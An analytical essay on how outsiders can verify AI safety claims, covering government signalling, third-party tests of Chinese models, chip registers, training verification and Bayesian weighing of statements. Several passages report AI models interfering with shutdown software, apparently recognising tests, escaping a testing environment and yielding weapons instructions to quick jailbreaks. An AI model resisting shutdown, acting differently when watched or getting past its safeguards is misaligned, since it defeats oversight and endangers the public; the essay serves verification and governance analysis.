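Suppose a trading partner accuses Norland of copying its models. If Norland is guilty and admits it, it loses 10 in sanctions. If it denies the charge, it has a one-in-five chance of being exposed and losing 15, made up of 10 in sanctions and 5 for lying. It would lose only 3 on average by denying, so it denies. An innocent Norland also denies, because it would lose 10 by confessing and gain nothing. Since Norland denies the charge whether or not it is guilty, a partner that thought it 60 per cent likely to be guilty before the denial should still think so afterwards.

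An unsupported accusation is also weak evidence if the accuser loses little by being wrong. The US government, for example, can accuse six companies and face few consequences if one is innocent.

An admission is far more informative than a denial, but governments rarely make one about themselves. The Soviet leadership denied its biological weapons programme throughout its time in power. Yeltsin could admit it because he could blame a system that no longer existed, although he had been the Communist Party's chief in Sverdlovsk when anthrax leaked there. New governments have less reason to protect their predecessors' secrets, which is one way elections help outsiders learn the truth.

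### Hidden failures of computer systems

A government that hid a dangerous failure of its own AI would be concealing something more serious than the copying at issue in the distillation dispute. Two documented cases are partly similar. In October 2023 a driverless car run by Cruise, an American company, struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to the federal regulator, and a year later it admitted to filing a false report. In Britain, the state-owned Post Office kept prosecuting branch managers for missing money and insisted that its Horizon accounting software was reliable, even after its lawyers had learned that the evidence for this was unsound. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data.

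Neither the Cruise case nor the Post Office case involved a state hiding the failure of an AI system. Cruise was a private company that deceived the government. The Post Office belonged to the state, but Horizon was ordinary software. Still, the two cases suggest how such a failure might come to light. California's regulator obtained the video of the whole accident. The branch managers compared their stories and fought in court for years, with help from a former engineer at Fujitsu, which had built Horizon. Both failures had victims who knew that something had gone wrong. If a military model escaped its controls during a test and officers shut it down before it harmed anyone, there would be no victims to complain, and outsiders would depend on someone inside to reveal it, as they did with Pasechnik.

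## Verification: which safety claims outsiders can check

Verification means checking a statement without relying on the sender's word. Outsiders can check some claims about AI safety without a defector's help. If a developer has released a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can check some claims about it within days. A rival may need a treaty and inspectors to check a claim about a military system.

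### What an outsider needs

Suppose Norland's national laboratory has released a model and its government makes the following claims.

| Norland's claim | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|
| The released model refuses to help with biological weapons | The model |
| The laboratory tested the model without its filters before release | The laboratory's test records or staff |
| The laboratory stopped a training run in May because of a safety problem | The laboratory's training records and access to its computers |
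| The air force never lets AI choose targets | The air force's systems and staff |
| Norland has no stronger model in secret | Every large data centre in the country |

Outsiders can test a released model without asking permission, but running it shows little about what the laboratory did beforehand. By September 2025, DeepSeek had reportedly finished an internal evaluation of severe risks but had not disclosed the results (Chang and Hsiao, *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*). Outsiders could not judge the quality of that evaluation by running DeepSeek's models. Other developers have let outsiders test models before release. In November 2026, for example, Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

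The claim that Norland has no secret model is the hardest to check. Inspectors can confirm that a declared model exists by looking at it, but they would have to search everywhere to confirm that there are no others. Weapons inspectors in Iraq had the same problem.

Open weights make testing more reliable as well as easier. If a company offers a model only through its own servers, it can change the model at any time, and a test result applies only to the version that was running that day. Downloaded weights stay the same, so two testers who disagree can test the same file again.

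### American tests of Chinese models

On 17 September 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that Z.ai had released in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI ranked the model first among open-weight models for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran their own tests and found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Attackers got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, while the same attempts failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

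The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 a month later. The model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

Each of these testers has relevant interests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had limited who could use its own comparable model, so it gains if readers conclude that unrestricted release is reckless. Irregular has tested models for American companies. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on chips. Still, all three measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability separately and reached similar conclusions. The figures on the model's safeguards come from Anthropic alone and are less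 certain.

CAISI has also reported results that favour Chinese developers. In July, its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) said the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and described its safeguards and security as "mixed". The model appeared harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, although NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, cautioned that anyone who runs open weights on their own machines can get around the safeguards. The same is true of American open-weight models. After testing DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

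CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A joint test is somewhat more convincing than a purely American one, because the British government has less at stake in the commercial competition between American and Chinese developers.

CAISI's choice of subjects is a larger problem than its measurements. The four latest model assessments on NIST's publication list all concern Chinese models. In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared DeepSeek with American models on security, but also on cost and adoption, which concern a trade office more than a safety tester. The administration also influences what CAISI publishes. Officials reportedly told it in June 2026 to pause its evaluation reports while the government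 carried out a new executive order, according to Asia Society, but the assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all appeared after that. In August Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published its results on how Chinese models manipulate their answers. Outsiders can't tell from the published tests how many others CAISI ran or what it found.

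### China Media Project's tests

In late 2025 China Media Project tested two Chinese chatbots, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, in English. In about five minutes, its researchers got both to give instructions for making illegal drugs, explosives, and chemical and biological agents. Britain's AI Security Institute had reported that its experts needed up to seven hours with some models. OpenAI had fixed the same weakness long before, and it terminated the China Media Project researchers' accounts after a single attempt.

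DeepSeek deserves some credit for disclosing in its technical papers that its model gave way to such attacks up to three times as often as comparable models. It also said that a "risk control system" on its service dealt with the problem. That claim was easy to test, and it failed when the researchers got the instructions through DeepSeek's website, where the system was presumably running.

China Media Project gave examples rather than rates, and did not explain how it knew that the instructions were accurate. It is also openly sceptical of Beijing's safety diplomacy, and its article used the results to argue against giving China the leading role in AI governance. It therefore had more reason to report failures than to look for successes. But anyone could have repeated the test on the same service at the time, which protects against bias better than a tester's neutrality does.

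### Chinese testers

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested both Chinese and American models for severe risks. Its researchers set two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and developers should stop developing or deploying one that crosses the "red line". In July 2025 the researchers reported on seven risks, including cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and found that no model had crossed a red line. Most models had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. They published a follow-up, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February 2026.

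The laboratory builds its own models, and a red finding would have implied that it or its partners should stop work, so it had a motive to set the red lines high. The yellow results are more believable because they were inconvenient for Chinese developers as well as American ones.

Concordia AI, which wrote the underlying framework with the laboratory, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance, but had no right to review or block the findings. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its predecessor and three rivals, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Concordia found V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities below those of the strongest open and closed models in all five areas it tested: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. The model was much safer than the April version, but its safety scores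 fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their methods to it. External guardrails recovered 18 to 47 of those points. FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle, according to Stan.

The dates given in press coverage of the Concordia test belong to different events. DeepSeek dated the model versions 24 April and 13 August, as their names show. Concordia tested the August version and published its report on Wednesday 25 November, though its web page carries the next day's date. The South China Morning Post reported the test on Saturday 28 November, and Stan's article followed the same day. By then DeepSeek's own customers had probably stopped using V4 Pro. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* ("DeepSeek V4.1 Flash goes official as the price war continues") that DeepSeek had announced it would send all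 V4 Pro requests to a newer model, V4.1 Flash, from 14 September until a successor was ready. The results still matter to anyone who runs a downloaded copy of V4 Pro.

Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group with roots at Tsinghua University, published its own tests of V4.1 Flash a month before Concordia, and AsiaOne reported on them. Both groups tested whether a model would interfere with software meant to shut it down, and their headline figures are easy to confuse.

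| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro, 13 August version | V4.1 Flash, 17 October version |
| Published | 25 November 2026 | Late October 2026 |
| Money from DeepSeek | Yes | No |
| Higher figure | 40 per cent, without guardrails | 39 per cent, after a warning that shutdown was imminent |
| Lower figure | 12 per cent, with guardrails | 2 per cent, when told to allow shutdown |

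The 40 and 39 per cent figures are therefore results for different models, and the lower figures measure the effects of different remedies. Someone who runs a downloaded V4 Pro without guardrails could still instruct it to accept shutdown, as Fangcun did with another model, but Fangcun's 2 per cent result may not carry over.

Both groups noticed that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia saw this frequently on the benchmark that measures resistance to shutdown. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or may treat it as a puzzle and behave worse, so the true rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower than 40 per cent.

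Concordia earns money from advising AI companies and would like more commissions. DeepSeek also chose when to order the test and which model it covered. Fangcun took no money from DeepSeek, but a month later it was working for Tencent, which develops competing models and is DeepSeek's largest outside investor. Neither connection seems to have led to a flattering report.

### From the model to the developer

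Tests of released models are better at refuting safety claims than at confirming them. If a developer says its model cannot help anyone make a bomb, one clear failure disproves the claim. Three hundred attempts without a failure show much less, because a model that fails 1 per cent of the time would still pass all 300 about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tester can therefore be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, and only for attempts like those tested. Even a lower rate could mean many failures for a popular chatbot, which receives millions of requests a day.

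Testing successive versions of a model can show changes in its developer's practice. Concordia's comparison of the April and August versions is good evidence that DeepSeek made its model safer in those four months, whatever its motives. If outsiders find that a model behaves badly without filters and the developer has published no such result, the developer either skipped the test or withheld the result. Outsiders can't tell which, but either reflects poorly on a company that had promised to test and disclose.

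China Media Project went further and treated weak safeguards as a reason to doubt Beijing's sincerity. This inference is weaker, because leaders might be seriously worried about loss of control even while their country's companies neglect chatbot filters, especially as Chinese regulators have concentrated on political content. The tests do show that Chinese regulation did not prevent a basic failure in two of the country's best-known models, so statements that cite strict Chinese rules as proof of safe models deserve less trust.

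Testing a released model cannot show outsiders what the company's strongest internal model can do, or whether an army has retrained the downloaded weights for its own purposes. An army could remove DeepSeek's safeguards by retraining, however well they worked in the released model.

### Inspection that reveals too much

Outsiders would need inside access to check safety claims about unreleased and military systems. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained why states seldom allow such access, even when both sides would save money by limiting their weapons. Monitoring thorough enough to show that a state is complying may also reveal enough to help its rival attack it. If no level of monitoring can show compliance without creating that danger, the states reach no agreement.

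Suppose Norland and its rival would each gain 10 from an agreement to limit military AI. Either could gain 6 more by cheating undetected but would lose 4 if caught. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, cheating is worse than complying when 4d exceeds 6(1 − d), which means d is above 0.6. The rival therefore insists on inspections that would catch a cheat more than 60% of the time.

Now suppose complete inspection would expose secrets worth 15 to Norland, and partial inspection would expose a proportional share. Norland loses 9 from inspection at 0.6, which is less than the 10 it gains, so it signs. If its secrets were worth 20, it would lose 12 from the same inspections and would accept them only up to 0.5. Its rival would still require 0.6, so the agreement would fail even though both governments were sincere.

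Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq after 1991, in the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, the three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. The Iraqi case shows the fear can be reasonable. Press reports in 1999 said that American intelligence had used the UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security services. During the Cold War, the superpowers dealt with the problem partly by limiting equipment that satellites could count. Their first agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, capped launchers such as silos, and neither side had to admit inspectors.

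The trade-off between verification and secrecy is harsher for AI than for conventional weapons, because an inspector can acquire a model by copying its weights but can't acquire a tank by learning where it is. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article from May 2026, some Chinese experts worry that joint evaluations with Americans could become a channel for collecting intelligence on Chinese companies. They would probably consider any inspection of weights and training data unacceptable. Testing a model without that access would be safer, but promises checked that way may be hard to enforce. American laboratories, which accuse Chinese companies of copying them, would hardly be more willing to open their servers to inspectors.

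Nuclear inspectors have worked on a partial solution called an information barrier, a device that takes a sensitive measurement and displays only a yes or a no. In 2009 Britain and Norway rehearsed dismantling a mock warhead using one. The inspectors saw a light confirming that the object was what its owner had declared, but not the measurements behind it. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements try to do something similar.

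### Accounting for chips

Advanced AI requires large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so a register of chips could be feasible.

1. Manufacturers record the serial number of each advanced chip and its first buyer.
2. Owners report where their chips are and tell the register when they sell, move or scrap any.
3. Inspectors choose a random sample and ask to see those chips.
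4. If a chip is missing, its owner has to explain.

Inspectors can check a country's declared chips by sampling a small share of them. If Norland has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. They need to see the chips' serial numbers, but not what the chips compute.

Owners who bought chips before the register began might not declare them, and smugglers wouldn't. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. China also makes its own AI chips, so a register that both governments trusted would need records from Chinese factories as well as from Nvidia's suppliers.

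Chips could also report their own location. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) proposed that a trusted server send a chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. This could show that a chip sold to Singapore isn't in Shanghai, but not which building it is in.

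The method is close to practical use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location partly from such delays. The software would help an honest owner prove where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it. The check would therefore need to be compulsory and hard to remove before it could support an agreement between governments.

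### Inspecting data centres

Outsiders can already find the largest data centres. The research group Epoch AI uses satellite images, construction permits and the size of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the biggest American sites use, and from that roughly how many chips they hold. Governments with better satellites can presumably do the same in China.

Smaller sites are much harder to find. Ten thousand advanced chips and their cooling need about 15 megawatts, roughly as much as a large factory, and Norland could put them inside such a factory.

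Inspectors inside the building could learn more without reading any data. They could check the number of racks against the register, seal the racks, and return at random intervals to see whether the seals are broken, as international nuclear inspectors do with stored material. They could also examine the cables, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly at high speed, whereas answering customers' questions usually requires only small groups to do so. If Norland declares that a hall is used only to answer questions, inspectors could check that no fast links connect its groups of chips, or install a meter, built by both sides, that records only the volume of traffic.

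The parts of such an inspection are familiar from nuclear safeguards and from the security audits that data-centre companies buy, but rival governments have not publicly tried the combination on each other's AI facilities. The owner would have good reason to worry about what else a meter might record, and the inspectors would have good reason to worry about whether someone had changed the cables after they left. The inspection would also take years to negotiate, while developers may change how they train models within months. More efficient methods could let a secret site do with 5,000 chips what had needed 20,000 when the governments signed the agreement.

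### Checking training records without seeing the model

Yonadav Shavit set out the best-known scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.

1. At random moments, each chip records a hash of the part of the model it is working on.
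2. The developer keeps a full record of the training run, including data, code and regular copies of the half-trained model, and gives the inspector only the hashes.
3. The inspector picks a short stretch of the run. On computers that both sides trust, the developer repeats that stretch from one saved copy to the next.
4. The computers report whether the result matches the hashes, and then erase everything.
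5. The inspector adds up the computing time in the records and compares it with the number of chips the developer owns. If a large amount is unaccounted for, the developer may have run something it did not declare.

This scheme could confirm that a laboratory stopped a training run in May, or that no run exceeded an agreed size, but not that the resulting model is safe.

Researchers have demonstrated parts of training verification on small models. Hengrui Jia and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) that a developer could prove it had trained an image-recognition model by giving a verifier records that let it repeat steps of the training. Others soon found ways to forge such records with less computation than honest training requires. Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which a forger can exploit.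 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud developed further checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). In experiments with small language models, these checks caught all the forgeries known at the time.

A stricter method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one party prove mathematically that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. It doesn't require trusted computers, but it is slow. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that proving one training step took 15 minutes for a model with 10 million parameters, although checking the proof took about a tenth of a second. According to Liu, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the smallest model in its new series, has 552 billion parameters, about 55,000 times as many. A full training run also takes a very large number of steps.

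Testing a secret model is easier than proving how someone trained it. In a 2024 pilot, the non-profit OpenMined worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute to run an evaluation inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The enclave hid the model from the tester and the questions from the developer, which matters when the questions are about biological weapons. The pilot used a small, old model as a stand-in. NIST's list shows that CAISI has since signed a research agreement with OpenMined. Between rival governments, the remaining obstacle would be the chip, since Beijing would have to trust an American processor to protect its secrets.

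Governments can also test secret models if they have the developer's trust. According to Asia Society, America's National Nuclear Security Administration has been testing Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment since April 2024 to assess how useful they would be to nuclear proliferators. This lets the American government check an American company's models itself, but foreigners have to rely on what Washington chooses to tell them.

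### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, have only begun to build their own means of verifying safety claims. They first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, the Americans talked mostly about misuse, and the Chinese criticised American restrictions on their industry. Some on the American side complained privately that Beijing had sent diplomats and general policy officials who did not engage with the risks of frontier models. Asia Society's account criticises both governments, since the American delegation also consisted of officials, from the White House and State Department, who lacked the technical capacity to evaluate a model. The talks did not continue after the American presidency changed hands.

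When Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, Beijing announced the new dialogue as a formal result of their summit, while Washington at first issued no statement. Little is public about the dialogue's meetings, including which agencies attend and whether they bring people who test models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent manages the American side because the dialogue grew out of trade negotiations he leads. Asia Society doubts that his small staff can coordinate all the agencies that will want to take part. It expects progress to take at least one to two years and to begin with dangers both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse, since neither wants terrorists to have those capabilities.

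The incident channel that the two governments announced in September doesn't verify anything by itself, because a message sent through it is just another statement. It could make silence riskier if they agreed on which incidents they must report, and how quickly. The one-page Chinese list of results had little room for such details. The Soviet government acknowledged the 1986 Chernobyl accident only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation, and states then agreed on rules for early notification. A model that escapes a laboratory might also leave traces abroad. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3 escaped a testing environment in August. A working channel could carry news of such an event before it appeared in a congressman's letter.

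Communication channels between the United States and China have worked badly in past crises. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government that suspects one of its own laboratories caused an accident may also be slow to answer.

### Early access under the American order

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the voluntary scheme for up to 30 days of early access to "covered frontier models". A developer can refuse and still release its model. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the scheme, and NIST has only a consultative role.

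Published accounts differ on what the government does with the access. Asia Society described a classified benchmark of hacking ability, which agencies use to decide whether a model counts as covered, and called the order the first American framework for classified evaluation. Tanner and colleagues noted that the order does not mention testing directly and gives no purpose for the 30 days beyond identifying covered models. They could not tell whether the scheme would connect with CAISI's agreements with the companies. The two accounts are compatible if the only planned evaluation is the one that decides which models are covered, but the order would then do little to establish whether a model's safeguards work.

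The government has a sensible reason to keep the benchmark secret, since adversaries would learn from a published threshold what American agencies consider dangerous and perhaps what those agencies can do. But secrecy removes the scheme's value as a signal to foreigners. If an American company announces that its model went through early access, nobody abroad can check how strict the review was. If the company announces nothing, the government may not have designated the model, the company may have refused, or both may be keeping quiet.

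In late 2024, CAISI's predecessor and its British counterpart published their pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Under the new order, a reader in Beijing can study the American government's findings on GLM-5.3 but may find none on an equally capable American model. China's regulators don't publish the safety assessments that companies submit to them, so a reader in Washington can't read those either.

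## How to weigh a statement as evidence

Outsiders can't yet verify most of what governments and laboratories say about AI safety, so readers have to decide how much an unverified statement should change their minds. Scholars of international law have faced a similar problem with treaties, and they can compare decades of signatures with what the signatories did afterwards.

### What signatures have predicted

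Human rights treaties resemble AI pledges in that other governments seldom sacrifice much to punish a broken promise. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) compared treaty membership with recorded practice in 166 countries over nearly forty years. On average, countries that had ratified the worldwide treaties had better records, but the gap was often tiny. On a scale of torture from 1 (little or none) to 5 (rampant), members of the UN Convention against Torture averaged 2.70 and other countries 2.76. After controlling for war, wealth, democracy and other influences, Hathaway found no treaty whose members reliably did better than expected, and several whose members did worse. Among full democracies, however, those that ratified did tend to do better.

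These figures don't show that treaties make governments crueller, because governments with bad records may be keener to sign, and monitors may uncover more abuses in countries that have joined. Hathaway's own explanation is that a treaty both binds a government and expresses its position. If nobody checks the government's conduct afterwards, it can get credit for stating that position without changing what it does.

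Article 21 of the Convention against Torture is an optional clause that lets other member states complain about a government's conduct. Accepting it mostly showed that a country was a democracy, which outsiders already knew. Countries that accepted the clause averaged 2.06 on the torture scale, against 2.85 for the rest, so it seems to separate governments much better than the treaty does, but among full democracies the averages were 1.59 and 1.67.

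*Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* argues that if ratifying had no downside, every state would have done it. This is a fair objection to the strict claim that ratifying has no downside at all. But insincere governments will still sign in large numbers if the downsides are small compared with the credit they get for signing.

Beth Simmons was more hopeful in her book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that treaties work through citizens who use them to make demands, and that this happens mainly in countries moving between dictatorship and democracy. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) explains that people in stable democracies have little reason to organise because they already have most of the rights in question, while people in stable autocracies have a reason but not the means. The point about democracies may not apply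 to AI, because their citizens have few established protections against dangerous models and so may still have a reason to hold their governments to a pledge.

Simmons also ran an experiment in the United States and Colombia, asking opinion leaders whether their government should follow rules against psychological abuse of detainees, even if this somewhat hindered intelligence work. Half of them read that the Convention against Torture, which their country had ratified, outlawed such abuse. The results suggested that people who know about a commitment hold their government to it. An AI pledge that hardly anyone at home has heard of lacks this public pressure.

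A good record of keeping promises can also mislead, because the promises may have been easy to keep. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) imagined a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, counts its mistakes and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra has switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which commitments to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore asked how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

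In a model of two countries that each start with a 100 per cent tariff, the threat of a trade war lasting two periods is enough to enforce a 5 per cent cut. Even the threat of a permanent trade war can't enforce a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating as cuts get deeper. A government that keeps ten shallow AI pledges has therefore given little evidence that it would keep a deep one.

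### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. An analyst estimates the odds of the claim before considering the evidence, then multiplies them by the ratio to get the updated odds.

Suppose an analyst puts the odds that Norland is sincere about AI safety at 1 to 1. Norland then signs a declaration that 90 per cent of sincere governments and 70 per cent of insincere ones would sign. Multiplying the odds by 90/70 raises them to about 1.29 to 1, so the probability that Norland is sincere rises from 50 to 56 per cent.

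The table compares the signature with two kinds of evidence about developers, using illustrative percentages. The last column shows how each would affect the view of an analyst who started out doubtful.

| Evidence | How many sincere or careful senders would produce it | How many insincere or careless senders would | Ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
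| Signing a declaration | 90% | 70% | 1.29 | 56% | 12.5% |
| Publishing reproducible test results before release | 50% | 10% | 5 | 83% | 36% |
| Saying nothing about tests | 95% | 99.5% | 0.95 | 49% | 10% |

A statement is strong evidence of sincerity only if insincere governments are much less likely to make it than sincere ones. People often consider only whether a sincere government would make it. Signing the declaration is weak evidence because most insincere governments would sign it, as would nearly all sincere ones. Publication before release is much better evidence that a developer is careful because careless developers rarely do it, even though half of the careful developers in the table don't do it either.

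The figure for insincere senders is also the hardest to estimate. If 25 per cent of careless developers would publish reproducible results, the ratio falls from 5 to 2 and belief reaches only 67 per cent. An analyst should try several values and check whether the conclusion still holds.

Treaty records provide a few real frequencies. In Hathaway's data, about 50 per cent of countries with no recorded genocide had ratified the Genocide Convention, compared with 47 per cent of those near the worst end of the scale. The ratio is 1.06, so if an analyst thought a country equally likely to belong to either group, learning that it had ratified would raise the probability that it belonged to the first from 50 to just under 52 per cent. Ratification rates for the levels in between ranged from under 10 per cent to 85 per cent. Genocide is rare, so small numbers probably explain some of that variation,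 and the 1.06 is only a rough guide.

A developer's silence about safety tests is stronger evidence of carelessness once other developers have begun to publish their results. If 5 per cent of careful developers and 0.5 per cent of careless ones publish, silence is normal for both groups. If 50 per cent of careful developers and 10 per cent of careless ones publish, silence lowers an initial 50 per cent belief that a developer is careful to 36 per cent. By SemiAnalysis's count, hardly any Chinese models come with safety results at launch, so one Chinese company's silence in 2026 is weak evidence of how it differs from its rivals. It would be stronger evidence after a few years in which most of them published.

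### Many statements, one decision

Multiplying ratios is correct only if each new piece of evidence would be just as informative to someone who had already seen the earlier ones. Suppose Norland makes seven speeches about keeping AI under human control. An analyst who gives each a ratio of 1.29 and multiplies them all will be 85 per cent sure that Norland is sincere, based only on statements that an insincere state could easily make.

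Ministries usually decide on a line once and then repeat it. After the first speech, perhaps 95 per cent of sincere governments and 93 per cent of insincere ones would make each later speech. Each repetition then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, so all seven speeches together raise the probability that the government is sincere to 59 per cent, compared with 56 per cent after the first speech alone.

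A later statement deserves more weight if an insincere government would have had a reason to drop the subject by then, for example after an election or when repeating the promise would upset an ally. Much of the repetition in the press deserves no extra weight. When DeepSeek published its risk policy in December 2026, several outlets described the same 12 pages within a day. Sina Finance (2026) credited its short notice, *DeepSeek发布开源AI风险管控文件*, to another Chinese portal. Five such articles are useful for checking a translation, but they still count as one statement by DeepSeek.

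### Competing hypotheses

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), CIA veteran Richards Heuer set out analysis of competing hypotheses, a method for comparing several explanations at once.

1. List every reasonable explanation, preferably with colleagues who disagree with each other.
2. List the evidence, including things one would expect to see and doesn't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and judge how well each item fits each explanation.
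4. Drop the evidence that fits all the explanations equally well.
5. Try to rule explanations out, and prefer the one with the least evidence against it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be wrong.
7. Report how likely each explanation is, including the unlikely ones.
8. Name future events that would change the conclusion.

The fourth step serves the same purpose as the likelihood ratio. Heuer's example was a high temperature, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but hardly helps identify the illness. If analysts in 2002 had compared the hypotheses "Iraq destroyed its weapons and kept poor records" and "Iraq is hiding its weapons", they might have noticed that missing records fitted both.

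*A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a CIA handbook, adds a checklist for spotting deception. Its questions fall under four headings.

| Heading | What the analyst asks | What to look at in an AI safety statement |
|---|---|---|
| Motive and opportunity | What would the sender gain by deceiving, and what would exposure cost? | Customers, investors and regulators; whether anyone can compare the claim with the model |
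| Past practice | Has the sender deceived before, in similar circumstances? | Earlier pledges; late or missing test results |
| Vulnerability of sources | Could the sender control what the source sees or reports? | Who paid the tester, chose the model and could block the report |
| Internal consistency | Do the details agree with each other and with other sources, and is anything missing? | Dates, translations and successive versions |

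The first heading seldom separates honest senders from dishonest ones, because nearly every government and company would gain from looking safe. The whole checklist can also mislead. Iraq in 2002 had a motive to deceive, a record of doing so, scientists it could frighten and a declaration full of gaps, but its central claim was true. The questions about sources would have been more useful for judging the Soviet doctors who explained the Sverdlovsk deaths to American audiences in 1988, since their government controlled what they could say.

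The experiments on Heuer's method are discouraging. Paul Lehner and colleagues reported in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008) that it reduced people's tendency to favour their first idea, but only among participants with no experience of intelligence work. Martha Whitesmith (2019) found no significant reduction.

David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami then measured accuracy in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018). They gave 50 intelligence analysts a puzzle with a correct answer. The analysts had to use clues of known reliability to estimate how likely a person was to belong to each of four fictional tribes. Half had just learned Heuer's method and used it. They were better than the untrained analysts at judging which clues were useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add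 up to 100 per cent, and then averaging across analysts, cut the error by 61 per cent.

A puzzle about tribes doesn't test the hardest part of real intelligence work, which is thinking of the right explanation, and Heuer's method might help more with that. Researchers have published hardly any comparable tests of the deception checklist. It seems sensible to use both to check that nothing obvious is missing, to write down numerical probabilities, and to have several people do this separately before averaging their answers.

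### DeepSeek's policy under three hypotheses

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026, which ties the release of open weights to a model's danger level, is a good case to practise on because outsiders can already compare several explanations for it. These explanations overlap, since a company can change its behaviour because a regulator told it to, so it helps to define each one by how DeepSeek would behave later if that explanation were true.

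- Real change: DeepSeek has altered how it decides on releases, and will follow the policy even where nobody outside is looking.
- Response to regulators abroad: it will do what foreign authorities can demand and check, and little beyond that.
- Reputation management: it will do what customers, investors and journalists notice.

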